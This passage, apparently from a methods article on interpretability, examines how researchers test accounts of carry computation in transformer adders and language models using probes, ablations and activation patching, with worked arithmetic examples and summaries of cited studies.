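Even a linear probe can do most of this by subtracting the last digit of the column's sum from the answer digit and checking whether the result is 0 or 1. This fails only when the column sums to 9 and a carry turns the 9 into a 0, which happens in about 5% of random problems. A carry probe is therefore most informative at a point where the network hasn't yet formed the answer digit. The five-digit adder of Quirke and colleagues has such a point, because it computes the carry into the hundreds four positions before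 the carry is needed.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, provide detailed evidence from reading alone, and it has this difficulty. They had Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, add three ten-digit numbers, so that the carry into a column could be 0, 1 or 2. At the last layer, as the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer, their probes read:

- the carry-in with 96.84% accuracy,
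- the last digit of the column's sum with 98.60%,
- the digit the model was about to write with 98.81%.

They also probed every layer. Accuracy on the digit values was near chance up to layer 23 and jumped at layer 24, while accuracy on the carry fluctuated in the middle layers and then settled at its peak together with the rest. When they probed the attention and MLP outputs separately, carry accuracy rose more sharply in the attention outputs. They take this as a sign that attention assembles the carry and the MLP layers then refine it. That may be right, but the carry is most readable where the sum and the answer digit are also readable, so these curves can't show that the model computes a carry and then adds it.

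The last-layer probe's score of 97% is also less impressive than it looks. When three numbers are added, the digits in the neighbouring column determine its carry-out unless their sum ends in 8 or 9. If all three carries are equally common, as they were in this test, those digits alone should give the right carry in about 96% of problems. Wen and colleagues don't report a score on cascades, a probe of an untrained copy or a probe of the digits alone, any of which would help in interpreting the 97%.

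The proposed explanation is that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the carry and rounds it down, so it doesn't need to store exactly 0, 1 or 2. The estimate is a tenth of the neighbouring column's sum, plus a hundredth of the next one's, and so on. For 147 + 255, the estimated carry into the hundreds column would be 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to 1. For 147 + 251, it would be 0.98, which rounds down to 0. Consistent with this, the model's off-by-one errors were concentrated where the estimate is close to a whole number. In most random problems the estimate is far from a whole number, so a carry probe would do well on them whether the activation held a discrete carry or a noisy estimate.

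The researchers also moved last-layer activations along a line between two typical states, which changed the model's answer from 4 to 5. However, the two states differed in the answer digit (4 and 5) as well as the carry (1 and 2). Pushing an activation towards a state in which the model writes 5 should produce a 5 whether or not the model uses a carry.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a similar pattern for carry probes on three-digit additions, with equal numbers of carries and non-carries at each decimal place. The probes' accuracy began rising at about layer 14 and reached nearly 100% at layer 19. Accuracy for probes of the sum itself rose sharply around layer 16 and also reached nearly 100% at layer 19.

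### What a failed probe counts against

Probe accuracy no better than the controls counts against an account that places the carry at a certain point. So does accuracy that falls to about 50% on cascades, even though the probe had plenty of them in training. The second result is more specific, because it suggests that the activation holds some information about the neighbouring column but not the carry.

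Both results cover only one layer, one token and one kind of probe. The carry may be in a different layer or at a different token, in which case the account is wrong only about the location. It may also be at the tested location in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, a network might mark a carry by shifting the activation one way when the column's sum is even and the opposite way when it is odd. A linear probe would find almost no sign of the carry, but a later MLP layer that also has the sum could still use it.

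Sun and colleagues found a case in which a probe failed because it assumed the wrong shape. They tried four probes for the digit that Gemma was about to write. The first was a linear regression, which assumes that the digits 0 to 9 lie in order along a line. It failed at every layer, and if the researchers had used only this probe, they would have concluded that the activations didn't contain the digit. The other three reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers: a logistic regression with separate weights for each digit, a small neural network, and a "circular" probe that projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. The circular probe did as well as the other two with only two weight vectors, apparently because the model arranges the digits roughly in a circle.

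A value can even affect a model's answer at a point where probes read it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count the objects in an image with 100% accuracy, then compared linear probes with activation patching. In the middle layers, probes read the total count poorly from the positions that show an object. Yet replacing an object's activation in a one-object image with the same object's activation from a two-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from those positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them did not change the answer.

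With more objects, patching in the middle layers often moved the answer only part of the way toward the donor image's count, for example from 1 to 2 when the donor contained three objects. The activations therefore seem to contain rough information about the count, which fits the weak probe scores. If a probe gives a weak result on an adder, it is likewise worth trying other probes and then patching before rejecting the proposed explanation.

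### The base-digit network

The clearest demonstration that readable steps need not be steps of the computation comes from Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained small transformers to convert numbers between bases, one digit at a time. The input gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, and the network has to write the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

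$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For $N = 500$, $B = 7$ and $D = 2$, one first computes $7^2 = 49$, then $500 / 49 \approx 10.2$, which rounds down to 10. The remainder of 10 after division by 7 is 3, so the answer is 3. (500 in base 7 is 1313, and positions count from the right starting at 0.)

The formula suggests that the network might compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then round the quotient down and take the remainder. The researchers trained three networks, each with ten layers and twelve attention heads per layer, from different random starting points. Their accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases kept out of training was 99.5%, 100% and 100%, an average of 99.83%.

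Linear probes then found every step in a plausible place. $R^2$ measures how well they predict a value, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At the token for $D$, the third of the three inputs, the probes could read $B^D$ at the first layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Two layers later, they could read the quotient there, both before and after rounding, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. They read the final answer best near the end of the network, at the output, with an $R^2$ of 0.94.

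Darade and Thorat ran two controls, with conflicting results. In the first, they predicted the same quantities directly from the raw numbers $N$, $B$ and $D$, and the $R^2$ was only 0.25 for $B^D$, 0.50 for the quotients and 0.33 for the answer. Taken alone, these low scores suggest that the quantities were readable mostly because of the network's computation. In the second, they probed copies of the networks before any training, and the intermediate steps were already readable to a substantial degree, in some cases almost as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for $B^D$ at the first layer, but at most 33% for the quotients.

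The disagreement probably arose because the first control was too weak. A linear formula in three raw numbers can't represent a quotient well. An untrained transformer turns the digits into hundreds of nonlinear combinations, which a regression can combine to approximate the quotient well. A fairer digits-only control for a carry probe would treat each digit as a category, as the network's tokens do, instead of as a number.

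To test whether the output uses what the probes read at the $D$ token, the researchers first blocked the output positions from attending to that token in different sets of layers. Blocking attention in the last six layers left 99.75% of answers correct. Blocking it in every layer except the first reduced accuracy to 35%, close to the 32% when they blocked it in every layer. The output therefore depends mostly on information from the $D$ token in very early layers, although the quotient is most readable there slightly later.

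They then tested what this connection transmits. An attention head reads another position through a key vector, which determines how much weight that position gets, and a value vector, which is the information that position passes on. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the $D$ token with those from a donor problem, at every layer, and left everything else at that token unchanged. Each receiving problem had three donors, which differed from it in only one of the inputs and had a different answer.

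| Donor differs only in | Answer stays the same | Answer becomes the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The connection transmits the requested digit position and nothing else that affects the answer, even though the quotient can be read at the token where the connection starts. If the connection also transmitted the quotient, a donor with a different $N$ would have delivered a different quotient and the answer should have changed, but it never did.

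The same replacement at the same layers controlled the answer almost completely when $D$ differed, so the zeros in the other two rows are unlikely to mean that the replacement was too weak to affect anything. When the researchers replaced the keys and values only at the second layer, where the blocking experiment had shown the largest effect, the answer became the donor's in 68% of cases on average, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three networks.

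A search for the connections that the networks need gave a consistent result. Keeping just 28% of the possible connections between positions left accuracy at 93%. In the remaining connections, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travelled to the output mostly along separate paths, and the researchers found little sign that the network combines them before then.

They reject only the account suggested by the probes, in which the network computes the quotient at the $D$ token and passes it on. They didn't work out what happens at the output positions, where the three inputs finally meet, so the network could still follow the formula by computing a quotient there. They suggest that the unused quotient could be readable at the $D$ token as a side effect, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and computations needed at the output positions therefore also run at the $D$ token.

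The same could happen in an adder. A probe might find the carry into the hundreds at the last digit of the problem, even though the network writes the hundreds digit from information it gathered separately from each column.

### Brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report a similar gap on a different task. Their networks have two layers with one attention head each, and complete sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. It doesn't strictly need the number of open brackets (the depth) or how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure (the distance).

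All three could be read to some extent. In the main network, the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 but with the true distance at only 0.35, so distance was never very readable. Removing the directions that the depth probe used had no effect on accuracy in four networks trained on harder versions of the task. Removing two directions for distance from the main network also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. By contrast, stopping the second-layer head from attending to the last open bracket lowered accuracy on brackets far apart by 97 points in the harder versions. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

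This is good evidence that the networks rely on finding the last open bracket, but weaker evidence that they don't use depth and distance. The researchers fitted the probes to the output of the last layer, after the second-layer head has already found the bracket. When they removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that the head uses to decide where to attend, its attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. They conclude that the head probably uses these directions, but they give no figures for removing random directions at that point, so some of the drop may come from damage to the vectors. A test of the carry should intervene before the part of the network that is supposed to use it, because a later intervention will have no effect even if the account is right.

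### Steering along a decoded carry

Dalton tested the carry itself in two versions of Olmo-3-7B. The early version had been trained on example answers, and the final version had been trained further with preferences and reinforcement learning. Both versions wrote out their reasoning before answering problems with two, four or six digits.

At the last token of the prompt, probes read the carry-in with an average accuracy of 71% in the early version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have given 57%. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes reached only 57% and 61%. These results are weak, well below the accuracy of about 95% that the neighbouring column's digits alone give on random problems. The small training sets may partly explain this. For example, only six-digit problems have a fifth and sixth column, and the probes on the final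 version had just 17 of those to train on. Dalton doesn't report scores on cascades alone.

The next step was to push the activation along the direction that the probe had found. If $u$ is that direction (with length 1), $c$ the true carry, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the average positions along $u$ of problems without and with a carry, the altered activation is

$$h' = h + (\mu_{1-c} - h \cdot u)\,u$$

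This moves the activation to where problems with the opposite carry typically lie and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. Dalton did this at one token and one layer at a time, on 73 problems that both versions answer correctly and in which flipping the carry should change exactly one digit. For comparison, Dalton also moved the activation by the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to $u$.

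If the direction controlled the carry, pushing the activations along it should have made the answer with the altered digit more likely. Compared with the random pushes, this push changed the log-odds of that answer by 0.004 in the early version and by −0.002 in the final one, and neither change differs reliably from zero. A change of 0.004 multiplies the odds by about 1.004, so the push had practically no effect.

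This counts only against the claim that this direction at these places controls the carry on its own. Dalton points out that the test would miss a carry spread over several tokens or layers, or one held in nonlinear features. The direction also identifies the carry only about 70% of the time, so it may have little to do with whatever the model uses.

The model can also get the carry from text it has already written. Dalton blocked the final version from attending to the sentence in which it applies a carry, and this disturbed the corresponding answer digit hardly more than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the previous sentence, where the model usually works out that carry, disturbed the digit more than blocking two random sentences, but it disturbed other digits too, so the effect isn't specific to the carry. If the model can recover a carry from nearby text, changing it in a single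 activation may have no effect even when that activation normally affects the answer.

Two stronger interventions didn't work reliably either. One used a learned subspace, a set of directions chosen by training to carry the effect. In the other, Dalton took the eight tokens just before the model worked on a column and replaced their activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test problems, this never produced the complete answer expected from the swap, and it made the expected digit more likely than the original one in only 42% of cases.

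Dalton also swapped activations between the two versions of the model to see whether later training had changed how it encodes carries. If it had, activations from one version should work less well in the other. On 15 pairs of problems with naturally written reasoning, the replacements shifted the model slightly towards the predicted digit, by about the same amount whichever version supplied or received the activations. Dalton treats this result as exploratory because the sample is small and the same kind of replacement had failed on the 64 test problems. Since the replacements never reliably transferred a carry within either version, the similar results can't show that both versions encode it in the same way.

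## Does the network need the part that the account names?

A network can hold a readable carry that it never uses, so testing an account also requires interfering with the network. In ablation, researchers overwrite the output of the part that supposedly holds the carry and check the network's answers. Many studies report only how far accuracy falls, which is weak evidence for any particular account because most parts of a small network affect its answers. Researchers can run a stronger test by using an account of the carry to predict the exact mistakes the network will make.

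### Predicting the mistake

Suppose one attention head supplies the carry into the tens and does nothing else. Adding the units produces a carry in 247 + 325 = 572 but not in 243 + 325 = 568. If a researcher forces the head into the state that means "no carry", the first answer should become 562 and the second should stay 568.

The researcher can also give the head the output it had on a random problem. The units of a random problem make a carry 45% of the time, and the tens digit should come out right whenever the random carry matches the true one. The probability of a match is

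$$0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505$$

If the head instead held the finished tens digit, a random replacement would be right only about one time in ten. The errors would also differ, because a wrong carry changes the tens digit by exactly one, while a random digit could be off by any amount.

| Output forced on the head | 247 + 325 = 572 | 243 + 325 = 568 |
|---|---|---|
| "No carry" | 562 | 568 |
| "Carry" | 572 | 578 |
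| Random problem, if the head holds the carry | 572 in 45% of runs, 562 in 55% | 568 in 55% of runs, 578 in 45% |
| Random problem, if the head holds the tens digit | tens digit right in about 10% of runs | tens digit right in about 10% of runs |

Cascades, in which one carry causes another, require a more specific account. In 147 + 255 = 402, forcing "no carry" into the tens should change the tens digit from 0 to 9. If the network computes the carry into the hundreds from the same head's output, the answer becomes 392. If it computes that carry separately, the answer becomes 492. Before running an ablation, a researcher should therefore write down which answers will change, which digit will change in each, and what the wrong digit will be.

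### What zero and the average mean to the network

In practice it isn't always clear which state a replacement puts the part in. The random replacement above, called resample ablation, at least uses a state that the part really takes. Zero ablation and mean ablation, which uses the average, may not. Zero has no fixed meaning. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. Take three imaginary networks, each of which signals the carry into the tens with a single neuron:

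| Neuron's value with a carry / without | Effect of setting it to zero | Average over random problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | same as "no carry" | 0.9 |
| 0 / 2 | same as "carry" | 1.1 |
| 5 / 3 | lower than it ever goes | 3.9 |

Zeroing the neuron in the first network changes 572 to 562. In the second network, it does not change 572 but changes 568 to 578. In the third, nobody can predict what the later layers will do with a value they never received in training.

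In the first network, the neuron's average value is 0.9, which it never takes. Mean ablation amounts to "no carry" if the later layers add a carry whenever the neuron exceeds 1, but to "carry" if they add one whenever it exceeds 0.8. Including more problems with a carry also raises the average, so the same ablation can give opposite results on two sets of problems.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. Let $a$ be the part's activation on the problem, $a'$ its activation on a matched problem of the opposite class, and $v$ the replacement. The "dose" is

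$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, −1 swaps in the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint between the two. Zeroing the neuron in the first network on 247 + 325 gives a dose of −1, which is an exact swap. Zeroing it in the third network gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4, which moves the neuron four times as far past the midpoint as the matched problem would. Two studies could therefore run very different experiments and both report "zero ablation of the carry neuron".

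Such side effects may account for some of the damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information that the network needs from inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which one part alone determines the label. If the part's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, but if the part's output is replaced with its output for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. Randomly replacing a carry also inserts misleading information, since half the time it supplies a definite wrong carry.

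Li and Janson then searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, on sentences where it has to supply the name of the person who receives something. For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. The best constant also contains no information about the particular sentence, so most of the damage from the usual methods came from misleading values.

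Researchers usually prefer replacing a part's output with its average to replacing it with zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so disruptive that the extracted circuit had to keep more parts to perform well. That is a fair reason to use the average when the aim is to find which parts matter at all. To test an account of a carry, it makes more sense to average over problems *without* a carry, because the account then predicts a definite answer. Running a second kind of ablation is also an easy check.

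### The one-layer adder of 2023

Quirke and Barez relied heavily on ablation to support their account of a one-layer adder. In their numbering, the third head provides the sum for the current column, the second provides information about the neighbouring column, and the first provides information about the column beyond that.

They first overwrote the network's activations at one token position at a time. A problem with its answer, such as 54321+77779=132100, takes up 18 positions, numbered from 0. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, averaged over the answer. They counted a loss above 0.08 as damage. Ablating any of positions 0 to 10, or the last one, left the loss at 0.07. Ablating one of positions 11 to 16 raised it to between 0.32 and 1.18. (The main text describes this as mean ablation, but the appendix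 describes it as zero ablation.)

They then recorded which answer digits went wrong, using more than 100 handwritten problems and 64 random ones. Ablating the "=" position made only the first digit wrong in 47 problems, and the next most common error pattern occurred in 7. Ablating each of the following five positions made only the next digit in line wrong in 72 to 97 problems. The researchers took this as evidence that each step computes one answer digit.

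In a one-layer network, however, this result is weak evidence about the method. The output of the heads and the MLP layer at one position can affect only the prediction of the next token, because there is no second layer of heads to move it to other positions. Ablating a position therefore damages the digit predicted there in any one-layer network, whatever its algorithm. The same experiment is informative in a two-layer network, where a carry computed at one position can be used to compute a digit several positions later.

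Ablating single heads gives better evidence. On problems that need no carry, replacing the output of the first or second head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while replacing that of the third head raised it to 3.7. The appendix gives different numbers, 0.016 and 0.062 for two of the heads and 4.712 for the other, but the pattern is the same. These results support the claim that one head supplies the column's own sum.

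Misleading values also contributed to the loss of 3.7. If the network had only lost the sum and spread its probability evenly over ten digits, its loss would have been ln 10, or about 2.3. A higher loss means that it often gave the correct digit less than a one-in-ten chance. The average output probably either resembled the MLP layer's usual input for a particular wrong sum or was unlike any input the layer received in training.

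For the other two heads, this test is weak. They are supposed to supply carries, and these problems don't have any. The small rise in loss is what one would expect if the average output happened to mean "no carry", but a head with no function would give much the same result. The account makes sharper predictions about problems that do have carries:

- Forcing the second head to "no carry" should make a digit one too low wherever the neighbouring column sums to 10 or more.
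- Forcing the first head to "no carry" should matter only where the neighbouring column sums to 9 and the one beyond it makes a carry. That happens for about 0.10 × 0.45 = 4.5% of digits in random problems.

Quirke and Barez report that the third head mattered most overall, the second less and the first little, as we would expect from these frequencies. They don't report whether the wrong digits were one too low.

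The paper leaves the MLP layer's table of 60 cases untested and suggests ablating the layer as future work. Removing the whole layer would show that the network needs it, but almost every account of a one-layer adder predicts that. A test of the table has to change one of the three inputs and check whether the digit changes to the table's entry for the new inputs.

The best support for the account is that the researchers used it to find a weakness in the network. The scheme covers only three columns, so they predicted a high loss on longer cascades, and then confirmed it. A second network, trained from a different random starting point with a different optimiser, had the same weakness and similar attention patterns. The high loss rules out accounts on which the network resolves every cascade, but any other method limited to a few columns would fail in the same way. The account is also incomplete,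 because the researchers didn't work out how the network computes the first two answer digits.

### Heads that control the carry in language models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, also checked the wrong values. They studied Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, three pretrained language models that write numbers one digit at a time. For each model, they first used activation patching to find the two attention heads that most influence whether the first answer digit includes a carry from the next column.

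They then removed the information that these heads bring from that column by setting the heads' attention weights on its two digits to zero when the model writes the answer digit. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows accuracy on problems where the carry comes directly from the neighbouring column, as in 44 + 28.

| Model | Unchanged | Two carry heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
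|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.21% | 34.80% | 96.99% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.17% | 17.51% | 88.92% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.33% | 1.47% | 96.84% |

As predicted, the digit changed to the one the column would have without a carry in 98.3% of cases for Llama2, 97.8% for Mistral and 99.4% for Gemma. These percentages must refer to the answers that changed, since Mistral still got about a third of the problems right.

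This is strong evidence that the carry reaches the answer through these heads, at least in Gemma. In Mistral, 35% of answers stayed right, which suggests that the carry also has another route. The heads might pass on a finished carry, or the two digits from which a later layer works it out. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because cutting off either signal would produce the same error. It also doesn't show whether each head is needed, because the researchers always ablated the two together.

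The same kind of ablation had less effect on long cascades. When the carry had to cross three columns that sum to 9, ablating the two heads most influential for that length lowered Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 25% and Llama2's from 48% to 42%. Gemma's fell further, from 81% to 50%. The drops in Mistral and Llama2 may have been small because the unchanged models could hardly tell cascades from matching problems without a carry, so they had little ability to lose. A model that gives the same answer whether or not a carry arrives can't be right in both cases, so its scores on the two kinds of problem can add up to at most about 100%. The two scores added up to 110% for Mistral, 92% for Llama2 and 118% for Gemma. This explanation is simpler than supposing that Mistral and Llama2 handle long cascades with other heads.

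Wang and colleagues also used these heads to correct the models. They stopped the heads from attending to the neighbouring column when no carry was due, and increased the relevant heads' attention to the column where the carry starts when one was due. Mistral's accuracy on 20-digit problems rose from 3% to 38%. But their program had worked out each carry in advance, so the gain shows that the heads can control the carry but doesn't show that Mistral had computed it.

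### When removing a part changes nothing

An ablation that leaves every answer unchanged does not necessarily count against an account, because another part of the network may supply the same information. Suppose that two heads each add 1 to the same direction in the residual stream when the units digits produce a carry, and that a later layer adds the carry if the total is above 0.5. Forcing either head to "no carry" leaves a total of 1, so the network still answers 572 for 247 + 325. Forcing both heads changes the answer to 562. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither supplies the carry.

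Real networks vary widely in how much of this redundancy they have. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) looked at models that answer questions about images, searching for heads that favour prior knowledge over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 such heads flipped many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases removing any single head was not enough to flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect.

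When one part of a network is removed, other parts sometimes do more. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This also happened in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain the effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of removing heads from GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. Three heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing them reduces the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads nearly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Removing the three main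 heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowers the preference by a further 0.57.

A backup can look just like a part that does nothing when it is measured in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore test the removal of each candidate with the main heads in place and again without them, and rank the candidates by how much the damage grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the main ones, the score fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

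An adder with six to twelve heads is small enough to test more directly. Six heads have 64 possible subsets and twelve have 4,096, and a researcher can ablate every one of them. For any two heads, the pattern of damage gives a clue to how they work together:

| How heads A and B work together | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one can supply the carry | little damage | little damage | much more than the sum |
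| B needs the output of A | large damage | large damage | about the same as removing one |
| Each contributes separately | some damage | some damage | about the sum |

Wang and colleagues found a pair of heads that seems to fit the second row. They trained another model, Gemma2-2B, on long cascades, and it developed a "detection" head and a "target" head. On problems where the carry crosses three 9s, accuracy fell from 99.67% to 55% without the detection head, to 52% without the target head and to 44% without both. Ablating the detection head also disrupted the target head's attention. This is stronger evidence that one head depends on the other than the scores are, since losing either head may already leave the model guessing, with little room for accuracy to drop further. Neither ablation affected problems where the carry crosses at most one 9, which the model still solved with its older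 heads.

A network can compensate for a removed head without a dedicated backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace part of this compensation to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so layer normalisation enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this can offset 30% of a head's direct effect on the output. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

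Compensation can also come from a later part that normally works against the removed one. If a head raises the score of the correct answer by $x$ and a later neuron lowers it by $0.7x$ in response, removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in GPT-2 small's naming task to two heads of this kind.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that compensation has any single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it does, and that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model and only looks like a reaction to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. When they gradually changed the signal from the most important neurons, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly linearly, with no sign of a backup switching on at some threshold. Of these, 52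 worked against the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved the same way. This is good evidence for the tasks they studied, but they tested only one answer position in each of the four models, and none of the tasks was arithmetic.

On either view, if removing a part of an adder changes nothing, this counts against the claim that the part is the only source of the carry, but not against the claim that it is one of several. This matters for the five-digit adder of Quirke and colleagues, which computes the carry into the hundreds twice. The next step is to remove all the suspected sources together. Since removing enough heads will break any network, a group ablation needs an exact prediction even more than a single ablation does. If the answer 572 becomes 562 and the answer 568 stays the same, the group supplied the carry. If both answers turn into arbitrary numbers,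 the group did other work, and we can't tell from the test whether it also supplied the carry.

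## Does a carry taken from another problem change the answer as predicted?

With ablation, it is often unclear what carry, if any, the replacement represents. Activation patching takes the replacement from another problem, where the researcher knows the true carry. The researcher then uses the explanation to predict what the network will answer when it receives that carry instead of its own. The answer will often be wrong for both problems, but it should be wrong by a known amount.

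### What can move along with a carry

Take the illustrative three-digit adder again, which writes the hundreds, tens and units at three "=" tokens. Suppose the account says that one second-layer attention head brings the carry into the tens to the second "=". To test this with 243 + 325 = 568 as the receiving problem and 267 + 325 = 592 as the donor problem, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Write down the answer that the account predicts for the altered run.
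2. Run the network on both problems, check that it gets them right, and save the head's output at the second "=" from the donor's run.
3. Run 243 + 325 again and overwrite the head's output at that position with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers run as usual and read the answer.

In the receiving problem, the tens digits sum to 4 + 2 = 6 and no carry arrives. In the donor, they sum to 6 + 2 = 8 and a carry arrives, so the column result (the digit sum plus the carry-in) is 9. The new tens digit shows what the head's output contained:

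- 6 means that nothing moved, or at least nothing that the network uses for this digit.
- 7 means that the carry alone moved, since 6 + 1 = 7.
- 8 means that the donor's digit sum moved and met the receiving problem's own carry of 0.
- 9 means that the whole column result moved.

The explanation predicts that the answer will be 578. If it is 598 instead, the network may still have used a carry at an earlier step, but this head doesn't pass it on separately.

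Some donors don't let us tell these cases apart. In 247 + 325 = 572, the tens digits also sum to 6, and the carry makes the column result 7. If the tens digit of the network's answer changes to 7, we could have transferred either the carry or the column result. If it stays at 6, we could have transferred either the digit sum or nothing.

| Receiving problem ← donor problem | Nothing moved | Carry moved | Digit sum moved | Column result moved |
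|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 + 325 ← 267 + 325 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 243 + 325 ← 247 + 325 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 267 + 325 ← 243 + 325 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 243 + 325 ← 261 + 325 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

(The entries are the tens digit after patching. In the last row, no carry arrives in either problem.)

The result also depends on how much the researcher overwrites. In this adder, both the digit sum and the carry have to reach the "=". Overwriting the whole residual stream at "=" after the second-layer heads would replace both, so the answer would be 598 even if the account were right.

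As with ablation, a 7 doesn't prove that the head passes on a finished carry, because passing on the donor's units digits could have the same effect.

### Interchange accuracy

To score many such transplants, let $x_j$ be the receiving problem in pair $j$ and $z_j$ the donor. Write $N(x_j \leftarrow z_j)$ for the network's answer after the patch and $A(x_j \leftarrow z_j)$ for the answer that the account predicts. With $n$ pairs,

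$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(x_j \leftarrow z_j) = A(x_j \leftarrow z_j)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they aren't.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the measure as an average over whatever distribution of interventions the researcher chooses, and this choice can inflate the score. They point out that if every problem serves as its own donor, interchange accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. Random donors also inflate the score, but less. For the carry into the tens, two random problems have the same carry 50.5% of the time, and the account then predicts no change. A perfect adder would therefore score 50.5% on random pairs even if the patched activation had no effect. It is better to report pairs with different carries separately from pairs with the same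 carry.

A single percentage also doesn't show how the patch failed. Two networks could both score 60%, but in the remaining 40% of cases, the patch might leave the answer unchanged in one network and move the whole column result in the other. An unchanged answer suggests that the carry has another route to the answer, while moving the whole column result suggests that the patched activation holds something other than a separate carry. Counting each of the four outcomes in the table distinguishes these cases.

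### Adding a carry and removing one

The transplant from 267 + 325 into 243 + 325 adds a carry. The reverse transplant removes one and should change 592 to 582. One transplant can succeed even if the other fails.

The two redundant heads from the ablation example each add 1 for a carry, and the threshold is 0.5. Patching one head in a problem without a carry raises the total from 0 to 1, so the network adds a carry. In a problem with a carry, patching one head only lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the network still adds the carry. If the threshold were 1.5, patching one head could remove a carry but not add one.

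A researcher who tested only one direction could therefore conclude that the head controls the carry completely, or that it has no effect. Different results in the two directions are a reason to patch both heads at once.

### A carry on a ring

Satariyan and colleagues applied this method to multiplication in October 2026. Their transformers have six layers and about 4.8 million parameters, and learn to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. Three networks trained with a space between neighbouring digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of new problems right. The researchers trained only one network without spaces, and it got 1% right.

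The spaces also matter for the analysis because the network predicts each answer digit at the space just before it. Every column therefore has a position with no digit of its own to represent, which the researchers call the column's prediction slot.

As in addition, the digit in a column depends on the column sum (here a sum of products) and the carry-in. The ring described earlier, with activations ordered by carry-in, appears at the slot for column 3 after the fourth layer. Problems in which no column receives a carry occupy only a short arc, while problems with many carries fill most of the ring. The researchers attribute this to the range of carry values in each group of problems, not to a change in the encoding. By the last layer, the activations no longer form a ring and are grouped by the answer digit.

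To test whether the network uses this code, they replaced the vector at one position after one layer with the vector from another problem, the donor. In the main experiment, the carry into column 3 was 10 in the receiving problems and 5 in the donors. For example, if the receiving problem's column sum is 43, its digit is the last digit of 43 + 10 = 53, which is 3. With the donor's carry, the digit should be the last digit of 43 + 5 = 48, which is 8.

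For each receiving problem, the researchers picked the donor with the closest column sum, which was an exact match in 90% to 96% of cases. The table shows how often the digit changed to the predicted digit. They call the layers blocks and number them from 0 to 5.

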